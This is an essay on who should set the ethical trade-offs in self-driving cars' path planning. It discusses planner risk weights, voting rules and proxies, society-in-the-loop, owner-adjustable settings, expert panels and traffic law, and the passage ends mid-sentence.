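# Voting and proxies for setting the ethics of self-driving cars, and the case for society-in-the-loop algorithms

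## Background: what a self-driving car decides, and three ways to vote on it

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software does the driving, including choosing the path in an emergency. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operated in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?*, a September 2026 report from the Swedish think tank Timbro, puts Waymo's fleet in mid-2026 at around 3,000 cars giving more than half a million paid rides a week. It also mentions driverless traffic in about twenty Chinese cities and a first European robotaxi service in Zagreb.

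A self-driving car's ordinary driving choices divide the chance of injury among the people in and around it, which is called risk distribution. A car that gives a cyclist more room may come closer to oncoming traffic, and one that brakes early for a pedestrian may surprise the driver behind. At present, the car's designer mostly sets the rules for dividing this risk (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026, *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*). The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan has proposed an alternative called society-in-the-loop, in which the public, and not only the operator, sets and monitors the goals of algorithms with wide social effects.

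### How the software picks a path

The planner is the software that sets the car's course for the next few seconds. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published one with open code in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which makes it fairly easy to see which parts of it involve moral choices. Their planner generates a set of candidate paths from the car's current position and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user nearby. It keeps any path that exceeds a fixed maximum risk only as a fallback. It gives each remaining path a penalty score, and the car takes the path with the lowest score. The planner repeats the calculation a moment later.

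Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, with harm scored from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the worst possible). The probability comes from a neural network's prediction of where other people will move. The harm comes from a formula that the researchers fitted to US crash records. Its main input is how abruptly the collision would change each party's speed, which depends heavily on mass. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bike, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 96% of the difference between their velocities, and the car's by about 4%. The formula also treats people inside vehicles differently from people outside them. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender, and the formula doesn't rank death against lifelong injury.

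The cost of an acceptable path adds up risk, discomfort (hard acceleration and jerks) and lost time. The risk part is itself a weighted sum:

risk cost = w₁ × (average risk) + w₂ × (inequality of risk) + w₃ × (worst possible harm) − w₁ × (responsibility discount)

The average risk term is utilitarian: it favors the path with the lowest total danger, whoever bears it. Inequality of risk is the average gap between any two people's risks. The term for worst possible harm favors the path on which the worst-off person could be harmed least, however unlikely that harm is, an idea that Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. The responsibility discount gives less weight to the risk to a road user who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule, but never reduces that weight to zero.

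Suppose a car with one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches. The risks below are invented and given in millionths. For brevity, the example uses only average risk and inequality.

| Path | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Average risk | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close, inside the lane | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| Pass wide, over the center line | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
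| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If only average risk counts, passing close ranks above passing wide, even though the cyclist then bears most of the danger. Passing wide ranks higher once inequality has enough weight (w₂ more than a third of w₁). Waiting is safest but delays the passenger, so whether the car waits depends on how much a few lost seconds count against other people's safety.

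Better sensors would improve the risk estimates in the table, but we couldn't use them to find the right values of w₁ and w₂. How much extra total risk to accept for a fairer split is a moral question, and whoever writes the code answers it by choosing the weights, even if they choose zero. The maximum acceptable risk is also a moral choice, one that governments already make implicitly when they set speed limits, as Geisslinger and colleagues point out. They left these values open, used equal weights in their own tests, and wrote that the final values should come from a "social consensus" among road users.

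Estimating risk also requires choosing whose view of the situation the planner uses. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. With good sensors the maneuver may be quite safe, but the other driver, who never saw the car coming, has reason to think it risky. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticize earlier planners, including the one by Geisslinger and colleagues, for estimating risk only from the self-driving car's side. Their planner can minimize the risk as it looks from the car, the risk as it looks to everyone else, or the average of the two. In one simulated left turn at a T-junction, the car turned before another vehicle arrived when it considered only its own view of the risk. On either of the other settings, it stopped and let the vehicle pass.

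Over 683 simulated scenarios, moving from the self-regarding setting to the averaged one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. Minimizing only other people's risk did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their equal-weights planner with a selfish one in 2,000 scenarios and found a similar shift. The car's risk rose, but the risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more. All of these figures are scores from the researchers' own risk models, not injuries, and the simulated road users followed fixed tracks regardless of what the car did. The exact percentages would probably differ on a real street, but in these simulations changing one setting was enough to shift risk between the car and other road users.

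### Crash dilemmas and the trolley problem

Passing a cyclist is an example of everyday risk distribution. Most likely nobody gets hurt, and the car only makes injury a little more or less likely for each person. In a crash dilemma, every available path harms someone, so the car's software in effect chooses whom. For example, a car might come round a bend when a pedestrian is in the road, too close for the car to brake in time. It can either continue straight and hit the pedestrian or swerve into a concrete wall, which would probably kill the passenger.

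Such dilemmas are rare, while cars pass cyclists often, but the same calculation can govern both. When no acceptable path remains, the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built ignores comfort and lost time and picks the path with the lowest risk cost. They cite a European Commission expert group that also treats dilemmas as the limiting case of ordinary risk management. So whoever sets the weights for passing cyclists also decides, perhaps without noticing, what the car does in a dilemma.

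Much of the debate about self-driving cars has nonetheless concentrated on the rare case, because it resembles a thought experiment called the trolley problem. In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only stay on a track with five workers on it or steer onto a track with one. Later versions put a bystander at a switch, or on a footbridge next to a large man whose body would stop the trolley. Most people would throw the switch but would not push the man, although each act would kill one person to save five. Philosophers have long argued about what could justify the difference.

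Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, thinks comparing self-driving cars to trolley problems is harmful. The bystander at the switch makes one choice and knows exactly what will result, whereas a car makes a long sequence of choices using sensors that miss things, and each choice only changes the probabilities of what happens next. A car that learns from trial and reward also couldn't discover the right answer to a dilemma by itself. Engineers would have to specify the answer first, then run the system through hundreds or thousands of such cases. The philosopher Patrick Lin, to whom Roff is replying, defends trolley cases as a way to isolate a single principle, such as whether numbers matter, from the complications of real driving.

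Roff seems right about how the cars work, and that is a good reason not to ask the public only about trolley problems. It is a much weaker reason for not asking the public at all, because Roff also says that people choose the objectives the car pursues, and wants those choices to be out in the open.

### Three ways of taking part

A member of the public could take part in such a decision in three ways. The simplest is to judge cases or general principles that an organizer presents, as millions of people did on the Moral Machine, an MIT website of crash dilemmas. This takes a lot of effort for people who have other things to do. A voter may feel sure that cyclists deserve more protection but have no idea what value of w₂ would provide it.

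A voter can instead delegate the vote to someone they trust, such as a road-safety engineer or a friend who cycles to work and reads the accident statistics. In *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting*, Green-Armytage (2014) proposes a system in which citizens vote directly on the issues they choose, delegate their vote on others, and take it back whenever they like. Unlike voters in a parliamentary election, they never have to accept a representative whom other people picked. Green-Armytage supports the system partly because people can have values without knowing which vote would serve them, and a delegate with similar values and better information can help. Delegates may also pass on the votes they hold to someone they consider better informed still. A system that combines direct voting with this kind of delegation is usually called liquid democracy.

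The third way to vote is through a voter model, which is software trained on one person's answers to predict how that person would vote on new cases. Virtual democracy means deciding each new case by a vote among voter models. This is appealing because a car picks a path many times during a trip, often in situations that no ballot listed, and people can't vote on each choice. A voter model has a narrower job than a delegate, who can think about the question and may know things the voter doesn't. The model only has to predict the voter's answer, so even a perfect one would reproduce the voter's mistakes.

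"Proxy" can mean either a delegate, who is a trusted person, or a voter model, which is software, so the two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Jason Millar also uses "moral proxy" for a device, such as a car, that makes ethical choices on its owner's behalf, a usage that doesn't involve voting.

### From many rankings to one decision

The car needs a single instruction, whether the rankings come from voters, delegates or models of voters. A preference profile lists how every voter ranks the options. A voting rule is a procedure for choosing a winner from a preference profile.

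Plurality, the most familiar voting rule, counts only first choices and picks the option with the most. The Borda count gives each option more points the higher a voter ranks it, and picks the option with the highest total. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one, and last place none. Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time and picks the one that a majority of voters prefer to each of the others, if there is one.

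Suppose five voters rank the three ways of dealing with the cyclist, and their preference profile looks like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Pass close | Pass wide | Wait |
| Two | Pass wide | Wait | Pass close |

Under plurality, passing close wins by three votes to two. It also wins under pairwise majority, since the same three of the five voters prefer it to both passing wide and waiting. Under the Borda count, however, the car passes wide. That option gets seven points: three from the voters who put it second and four from the two who put it first. Passing close gets six points, from its three first places, and waiting gets two.

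The voters' rankings are the same in all three counts. Passing close wins under plurality and pairwise majority because three people rank it first, although the other two rank it last. Under the Borda count, those two last-place rankings lower its score enough that it loses to an option no one ranks last. If the two voters in the minority are the ones who ride bicycles, the organizer's choice of voting rule moves some risk toward or away from them.

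## Why the public might decide, and who else could

In online surveys in 2015, most participants thought that a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save a much larger number of pedestrians, but they were far less keen to buy such a car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, took this gap as a sign that buyers choosing individually may not produce the traffic they would all prefer. The study, published in *Science* in 2016, is still the usual starting point for arguments for deciding collectively.

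### Approving of one car and buying another

The researchers ran six surveys, each with 182 to 451 participants. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how the cars should work on a scale from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimize casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, average approval was 23%.

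Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but they were less inclined to buy one. In the third survey, some participants imagined riding with a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but only 33 as a program for a car they would buy.

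The last two surveys asked about a law requiring every self-driving car to minimize casualties. Average support was below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warn that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a casualty-minimizing rule would prevent another 10. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would need 100 years to make up for the lives lost.

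The surveys are better evidence of people's moral opinions than of what they would buy, since nobody spent any money. Readers of *Science* may also have been left with too pessimistic a view of buyers. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the casualty-minimizing car, and that most cars carry only a driver. This is only partly reassuring, because few people buy a car only for the trips they take alone. Bonnefon and colleagues also expected that attitudes might change as the technology became familiar, and people who hail a Waymo today aren't buying a car.

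The results are also awkward for supporters of a public vote, because the outcome would probably depend on the question. These participants would easily have chosen the casualty-minimizing car as the most moral, but they would probably have rejected a proposal for the government to require it.

### A game between two owners

Bonnefon and colleagues call the situation a social dilemma, because each person gains by free-riding on everyone else's restraint. In a small game that illustrates this, Ana and Ben each own a self-driving car and choose between a setting that minimizes total harm and one that protects the owner. The table gives invented figures for each person's yearly risk of dying on the road, in deaths per 100,000.

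| | Ben's car minimizes total harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's car minimizes total harm** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 4, Ben 1 |
| **Ana's car protects Ana** | Ana 1, Ben 4 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Ana doesn't need to know what Ben will choose, because protecting herself lowers her risk either way. If his car minimizes total harm, she can cut her risk from 2 to 1. If his car protects him, she can cut it from 4 to 3. Ben can reason in the same way, so both choose protection and face a risk of 3 when they could have had 2. Neither can fix this alone, since whoever switched back would face a risk of 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

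The preferences in the 2016 study can be consistent, although *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which proposes training self-driving cars on people's moral judgments, describes them as "deeply inconsistent". Ana can want a rule that makes every car minimize total harm and still, without contradiction, choose a protective car for herself when there is no such rule.

The dilemma depends, though, on how much danger a protective car shifts onto other people. In the table, switching to the protective setting lowers the owner's risk by 1 and raises the other person's by 2. If it raised the other person's risk by only 0.5, Ana and Ben would each end up at 1.5 by protecting themselves, which is better than 2, and there would be no dilemma. The simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that a protective car shifts a lot of danger, because pedestrians and cyclists gained more safety under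 their equal-weights planner than the car lost.

A binding rule would get Ana and Ben from 3 down to 2, but the game doesn't determine who should write it. Either a government order or an agreement between carmakers would work.

### The person on foot

Suppose Carla, who walks to work, also faces a risk of 2 when both cars minimize total harm. Ana and Ben then find a setting that protects anyone inside a car, which lowers their own risk to 1.5 each and raises Carla's to 5. Both owners would agree to it, even though it raises the total risk from 6 to 8. Carla has no car to reprogram and nothing to offer them in exchange for rejecting the setting.

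Economists call a harm that a decision imposes on outsiders a negative externality. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gives the example of cars that put too much weight on the safety of the passengers who pay for them, which may expose pedestrians to extra risk. This is a better argument for involving the whole public than the game between owners, because even a unanimous agreement among owners could be unfair to pedestrians.

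It still doesn't prove that Carla should have a vote, because a conscientious regulator could count her interests without asking her. But the regulator would then have to decide how long Ana and Ben should be delayed for a given gain in Carla's safety, and it isn't obvious why the regulator's answer should count for more than theirs.

### Society-in-the-loop

Rahwan, who also worked on the surveys, sums up society-in-the-loop as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person supervises an automated process and steps in to correct its mistakes, as a pilot does with an autopilot. The supervisor can also be held responsible, and so has a reason to prevent harm.

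This works well when everyone wants the same thing. Everyone on the plane wants to land safely, so the pilot doesn't have to choose between passengers. Rahwan thinks it works badly for an algorithm that controls millions of cars, because the people affected have competing interests and an expert supervisor has no special authority to decide between them.

Political philosophers have long had a name for the way a society settles such conflicts. In social contract theory, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, a government is legitimate because the people it governs consent to it and get security and cooperation in return. Rahwan wants a similar agreement about algorithms. Society would have to agree on two things:

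- **Trade-offs between values.** Privacy can conflict with security, and different definitions of fairness can conflict with each other. For a car, safety conflicts with getting there on time.
- **Who gets the benefits and who bears the costs.** If self-driving cars make the roads safer, passengers could get most of the improvement, or pedestrians could.

He describes three gaps between this proposal and current practice. The first is that lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting moral hazards but often can't express what they want in a form that engineers can build. "Take due care around cyclists" is a sensible demand, but engineers have to choose a number for w₂ in the planner described earlier.

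Another gap is in measuring and negotiating harms to third parties. Rahwan compares this with setting a speed limit. A limit of zero would eliminate accidents but also driving, so regulators look for a compromise and adjust it as they learn. But a speed limit is a single number that everybody can see, while a car's trade-off between passengers and pedestrians may result from hundreds of small design choices. The trade-off can also change as the software learns from experience, without any programmer intending it.

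The last gap is in checking that the cars follow a trade-off once the public has agreed on it. Reading the source code of a learned system reveals little about how it will behave, so Rahwan would have auditors test its behavior instead.

To fill the gaps, he points to existing tools, including the Moral Machine for collecting values and voting theory for combining them. He also mentions an algorithm by Derek Leben that derives a car's choices from a hypothetical agreement rather than from a poll. Society-in-the-loop works at the pace of legislation, with people giving feedback on the rules and not on individual driving decisions.

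### Leaving it to the owner

Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, thinks the person in the car should choose, and draws on the example of the implantable defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. A patient near the end of life may not want resuscitation, but the device will resuscitate her unless it is turned off. Millar calls the device a moral proxy because, on or off, it carries out a moral decision on behalf of whoever chose the setting. Doctors used to make such decisions for their patients, often without asking. Under current medical ethics, the patient decides, and she must understand the options, choose freely and be able to change her mind.

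Millar applies the same standard to a car. Steve is approaching a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. If Google's engineers programmed the car to protect its passenger, it acts as Google's proxy, although Steve may believe he ought to risk his life for a child. Millar considers it paternalistic to leave Steve out of the decision, even if the engineers guess his wishes correctly. He thinks designers should offer Steve the settings and explain what they mean.

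The patient's setting mainly affects the patient, while Steve's setting determines whether somebody else lives. Millar would rather have Steve choose than the manufacturer because Steve's life is at risk and the manufacturer's isn't, but the child's life is at risk too. His argument gives Steve a strong claim to accept more danger for himself, but a much weaker one to impose danger on other people.

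Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe how an owner could control the car's ethics. Their knob has an altruistic setting that favors other people, an egoistic one that favors the passenger, and an impartial one in between. Because real outcomes are uncertain, they also describe a knob with a continuous range of settings. The passenger gives their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of death and takes the path with the lower result.

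Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If staying had only a 70% chance of killing the pedestrian, it would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both people equally would still swerve.

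The knob has a legal advantage. Drivers who save their own lives by harming someone else can sometimes plead necessity, a defense for people who break the law to escape serious danger. A programmer who writes the same choice into code is in no danger, so the defense may not apply. It might cover a passenger who set the knob, though the passenger could still owe compensation and would probably pay more for insurance. Contissa and colleagues also expect people to accept the cars more readily if they can choose the setting.

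Even if owners can set the knob themselves, society has to decide how much risk they may impose on others. At a weight of 0.95, for example, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and leave each legal system to set a limit on selfishness. The public could set that limit and still let owners choose any less selfish setting.

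Gogoll and Müller would replace the knob with one mandatory setting for all cars. Their argument, which Bracanović quotes at length in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, is essentially the one about Ana and Ben. Even owners who were willing to sacrifice themselves at first would notice selfish owners taking advantage of them, and would eventually switch. Only the state can prevent this, by requiring every car to minimize the harm to all people affected. Gogoll and Müller derive that rule from a thought experiment about what self-interested people would agree to. They don't poll anyone, so their argument also supports setting a common rule without a vote.

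Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings, and wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another. On this view, a mandatory setting takes a moral decision away from the individual and gives it to the state. This is a serious objection to programming the car for crash dilemmas, but it doesn't help with ordinary driving, where a car with no such rule still has to pass Carla at some distance or other.

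### Carmakers and the market

Carmakers have a reasonable claim to decide. They know what their sensors can detect, they can change the software quickly, and they can lose lawsuits and customers if they get it wrong. A company that had to pay in full for every injury its cars caused would have a financial reason to minimize total harm, even without ethicists or a public vote.

Contissa and colleagues expect carmakers to favor passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent. The computer scientist Dirk Riehle, in *The Argument For a Moral Machine in Autonomous Driving*, expects almost the opposite from robotaxi companies, because a taxi company can use its contract with passengers to limit what it owes if they die. It has no contract with people on the street, so their deaths would be the bigger financial risk. If both predictions are right, the same crash could end differently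 depending on whether the passenger owned the car or was riding in a robotaxi.

Riehle proposes that passengers carry their moral values on a device, perhaps a phone, and transfer them to the taxi at the start of a ride. He had earlier pitched a version for privately owned cars to several companies, which turned it down because they thought nobody would buy a car that asked whether they valued their own life above a grandmother's. That suggests another problem with leaving the choice to the market, since customers can't reward a good answer if companies prefer not to raise the question.

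### A panel of experts

In Robohub's *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* (2016), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, made a practical case for letting experts decide. Regulators would appoint a panel, and developers could submit hard ethical questions to it for a ruling. A developer who followed the ruling would not be responsible for the result. Templeton thinks companies would welcome this, since they don't want to make such decisions or answer for them.

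The panel would include people with technical skills, who could foresee the practical consequences of a ruling. Requiring a car to favor motorcyclists without helmets, for instance, would mean building a car that can recognize helmets. If that delayed the technology, more people might die in ordinary crashes than the rule could save. Templeton also expects the panel to spend most of its time on everyday matters, such as whether a car may go 10 mph over the limit when 80% of the traffic does, or push into a lane when nobody lets it in.

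Germany tried something similar in 2017, when a government-appointed ethics commission published 20 principles for automated driving, though it did not rule on individual questions. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the principles include putting human life before property and ignoring personal attributes in a crash. Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023) credits the experts' report with paving the way for Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act.

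But their expertise covers only part of the question. Engineers can estimate how many injuries a wider passing distance would prevent and how much it would slow traffic, but they have no special knowledge of how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one injury. Rahwan accepts that the public can't master every technical policy, but he argues that experts can inform a society's values without being entitled to dictate them. Templeton's panel would also excuse companies for injuries to people who had no say in its rulings. The panel would be easier to defend if it worked out the options and their consequences, and the public chose the trade-off.

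### The rules of the road

The Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes thinks the public has already decided. In a 2023 Stanford HAI interview, *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he says that traffic laws and the way courts interpret them form a social contract for drivers. Its core is a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable care not to hurt other road users. Gerdes and collaborators at Ford turned this into instructions for a car.

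Under the principles that D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) set out in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, the car must keep its duty of care to everyone, and may not break that duty to one person in order to help another. It must follow the traffic code unless breaking a specific rule is the only way to avoid an imminent collision.

In their example, a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of a car on a two-lane road. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the double yellow line to avoid the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even if it will hit the pedestrian. The car doesn't compare the number of people on each side or estimate who would survive. The person in the oncoming vehicle was obeying the law and had nothing to do with the emergency, so the car may not put them at risk.

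Traffic law is a serious alternative to a public vote, partly because it also has democratic origins. Elected legislatures wrote the traffic codes, and judges and juries have applied them to real crashes for more than a century, with far more deliberation than anyone gives to an online survey. Legislators could also change how the cars behave by changing the law, which is a less reliable way to change how people drive.

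The law gives much less guidance about ordinary risk. The model US traffic code requires drivers to keep a "reasonable and prudent" following distance, but a self-driving car needs that distance in meters. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that turning such words into specifications takes human judgment. They surround the car with a minimum distance that satisfies its duty of care, but somebody has to choose that distance. If it is too large, the car holds up traffic and may rule out swerves that could prevent a crash. In the earlier cyclist example, the duty of care might forbid passing very close, but it wouldn't determine how long the car should wait behind the cyclist before crossing the center line.

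Even speeding, where the law looks clear, divides people who have thought about it. D'Amato and colleagues would forbid it except to avoid a collision, while Templeton would let cars keep up with traffic. In Britain, the Law Commission, an official body that reviews the law, asked for comments on whether automated cars should sometimes exceed the limit, mount the curb or edge through pedestrians. According to MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), the Commission suggested applying the tolerance police allow human drivers, which is 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, note that researchers have tried to define good driving for over a century and still have no shared framework.

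Existing law therefore seems a good starting point, and perhaps enough for many crash dilemmas. But it allows a range of ways to drive, which spread the risk differently, and the public hasn't yet chosen among them.

### Is this just regulation?

A skeptic might say that society-in-the-loop is only a new name for regulation, because governments already consult the public, write rules and inspect companies. Rahwan himself says that his ideas aren't entirely new, that modern societies are in theory already society-in-the-loop systems, and that his proposal would need government regulation and industry standards to work.

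A case that ordinary regulation could miss is one way to test the complaint. Suppose two fleets drive the same distance in the same city, and each is involved in 20 deaths a year. One fleet's crashes kill 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians, while the other's kill 4 passengers and 16 pedestrians. A safety regulator who checks only the total would approve both or neither. Society-in-the-loop requires the regulator to count the groups separately, ask the public which division of deaths is acceptable, and check after each software update whether the cars still produce it.

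A regulator could do all of this without giving it a new name, and the Law Commission's request for comments was already a step toward it. So the skeptic is mostly right that no new institutions are needed. The useful part of Rahwan's proposal is that regulators should explicitly ask the public to choose how risk is divided, instead of letting the division emerge from the software. He leaves open which choices should go to a vote.

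## What a vote can settle, and what it should not decide

The philosopher John Harris compares polling people about crash dilemmas to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. If he is right, no question about the ethics of self-driving cars should be put to a vote. Other critics would allow votes on some questions but not on others, such as whether a child's life should count for more than a pensioner's.

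### Preferring a rule doesn't make it right

In his attack on the Moral Machine, Harris says that majorities aren't necessarily right, and that public morality grows slowly out of history, literature and personal experience. Visitors to the website answer on the spot, as if playing a computer game.

A majority can be wrong. If 60% of a town wants cars to pass cyclists closely, we still don't know how much danger cyclists ought to bear. One reason to hold a vote is that it might be a good way to find the morally right answer. Another is that it might be a fair way to settle a disagreement, whether or not the answer is right. The comparison with a majority believing the Earth is flat counts only against the first reason.

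Suppose that, on streets without a sidewalk, Ana wants cars to leave pedestrians a gap of 1 meter and Carla wants 2. The cars need a single rule, and neither woman has authority over the other. If the town votes for 1.5 meters, Carla can still believe the majority is mistaken and campaign to change the rule, while accepting that she had as much say as anyone else. People often treat elections this way, and few supporters of a losing party conclude that they were wrong about taxes.

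Defending the vote as fair also limits what it can decide. The vote has authority over Carla because it treats her as Ana's equal. The town couldn't use that authority to decide that Carla's life matters less than Ana's, because doing so would deny the equality that made the vote fair.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving*, reply to Harris mainly by asking who would do better. They cite research by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that any level of philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgments less affected by the order and wording of the questions. They also point out that some philosophers, such as David Miller, test theories of justice partly against ordinary people's beliefs about it. If relativists are right that moral truth depends on a group's beliefs and practices, public opinion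 matters even more.

The appeal to relativism is the weakest of these replies, because an organizer can't realistically wait for philosophers to settle whether relativism is true. The research on philosophers is more useful, but it only undermines the experts' claim to better judgment, without showing that the public has good judgment.

Harris's complaint about snap answers is harder to dismiss, but it concerns how the Moral Machine asked its questions, and the organizer of a vote could give voters a month and a briefing. Bonnefon, who helped create the website, says it was never meant to decide by poll what cars ought to do. But he regrets that Germany's ethics commission gave citizens no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed.

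### Do moral mistakes cancel out?

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggest that a system built from many people's moral views might be morally better than any one person, because idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

Suppose a yes-or-no question about the cars has a right answer, and each voter has a 60% chance of choosing it, independently of the others. A majority of three voters then has a 64.8% chance of being right, which is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

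The next table shows what happens when the assumptions fail.

| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time, independently | Each right 40% of the time, independently | Each right 60% of the time, all copying one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 60% |
| 101 | About 98% | About 2% | 60% |

If voters do worse than chance, a large enough electorate will almost certainly choose the wrong answer. If they all take their opinion from the same newspaper, their majority is no more reliable than a single voter, however many of them turn out.

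A shared prejudice does similar damage when the organizer averages numbers. Suppose a cyclist's safety deserves a weight of 10 on some scale. Four voters with no common bias might answer 7, 9, 11 and 13, which average 10 because their errors cancel. If all four grew up thinking of cyclists as a nuisance and each answered 3 points lower, the average would be 7. Adding a million voters with the same prejudice would make the organizer more confident in that average without bringing it closer to 10.

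Conitzer and colleagues did write "idiosyncratic" and claimed only that the combined system may be better. But they didn't spell out the conditions, and their paper gives a reason to doubt one of them. They note that the description of a dilemma, or even the order of the dilemmas, can change people's answers. Every voter reads the same ballot, so a slanted question pushes them all in the same direction.

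It's also hard to find out whether voters do better than chance. We can check a forecaster's predictions against what happened, but we have no similar way to check a judgment about how much delay a pedestrian's safety is worth, and there may not even be one right answer. Supporters of a public vote would therefore do better to argue that it is fair than that it is accurate.

### Can the public judge technical policy?

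A vote can be fair and still be a bad idea if the voters don't understand the question. The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought this was a problem for most policy questions. He wrote in the 1920s that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". Nobody can be well informed about every subject, and even an expert on medicine may know little about monetary policy. Lippmann wanted the public to act as a check on those in power, relying on experts who disagreed with one another and on journalists who made the dispute easy to understand.

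Rahwan sees a lot of merit in Lippmann's argument, but thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's part in shaping moral norms, which experts can inform but not dictate. He wants the public's values to influence the standards we use to judge experts and algorithms.

The division of labor between facts and values is sensible, but people's votes on values can depend on what they believe about the facts. Someone's view on whether cars should wait behind cyclists may depend on how many injuries they think waiting prevents. If a voter thinks it would save 500 lives a year and the real figure is 5, we learn little about the voter's values from the vote. An organizer could avoid much of this problem by putting consequences on the ballot. Voters would choose between, say, one extra minute per trip with 20 serious injuries a year and two extra minutes with 15, and engineers would work out which settings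 produced those results.

Engineers can also say which choices a car can carry out. Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, points out in *Enter Technico* that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. Current cars therefore couldn't reliably carry out the result of a vote on whether to save two doctors or three children.

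Hölzer goes further and argues that braking should be the default in a crash. Swerving takes the car toward people it may not have detected and who may move unpredictably, and leaving the road adds the risk of rolling over. He cites in support a United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping systems, which allows a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe as braking for everyone concerned, won't cause a collision with someone else in the car's path, and won't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

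If Hölzer is right, many crash dilemmas have a technical answer and there is little reason to vote on them. His employer has an obvious interest in simple rules, but the argument about uncertainty is still good. It doesn't apply to everyday driving, though, because a policy of braking in emergencies doesn't determine how fast a car should drive past a school.

### One rule for a divided population

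In *The compromise of the machines*, an essay for the left-wing British Fabian Society, Harry Farmer argues that the trouble with a common rule for self-driving cars is political. Liberal democracies try not to impose fundamental moral values on their citizens. People with different outlooks can often support the same policy for different reasons, and when they can't, governments tend to look for a compromise that favors neither side. Farmer thinks such a compromise is impossible for self-driving cars, because choosing their principles means choosing which moral principles are best.

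Farmer doesn't think letting individuals choose would be any better. People can't foresee everything a principle will make a car do, so they would bear responsibility for results they never expected. Someone might be happy with saving the greatest number until they came across a case where it seemed appalling. Farmer therefore wants one set of principles for all cars, but he doesn't want to choose it by an ordinary ballot, because people form their opinions largely in private and vote in secret, which puts little pressure on them to agree.

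Instead, he proposes something like a citizens' assembly, which brings members of the public together and gives them time and information to reach a considered judgment. Farmer expects this to have two benefits:

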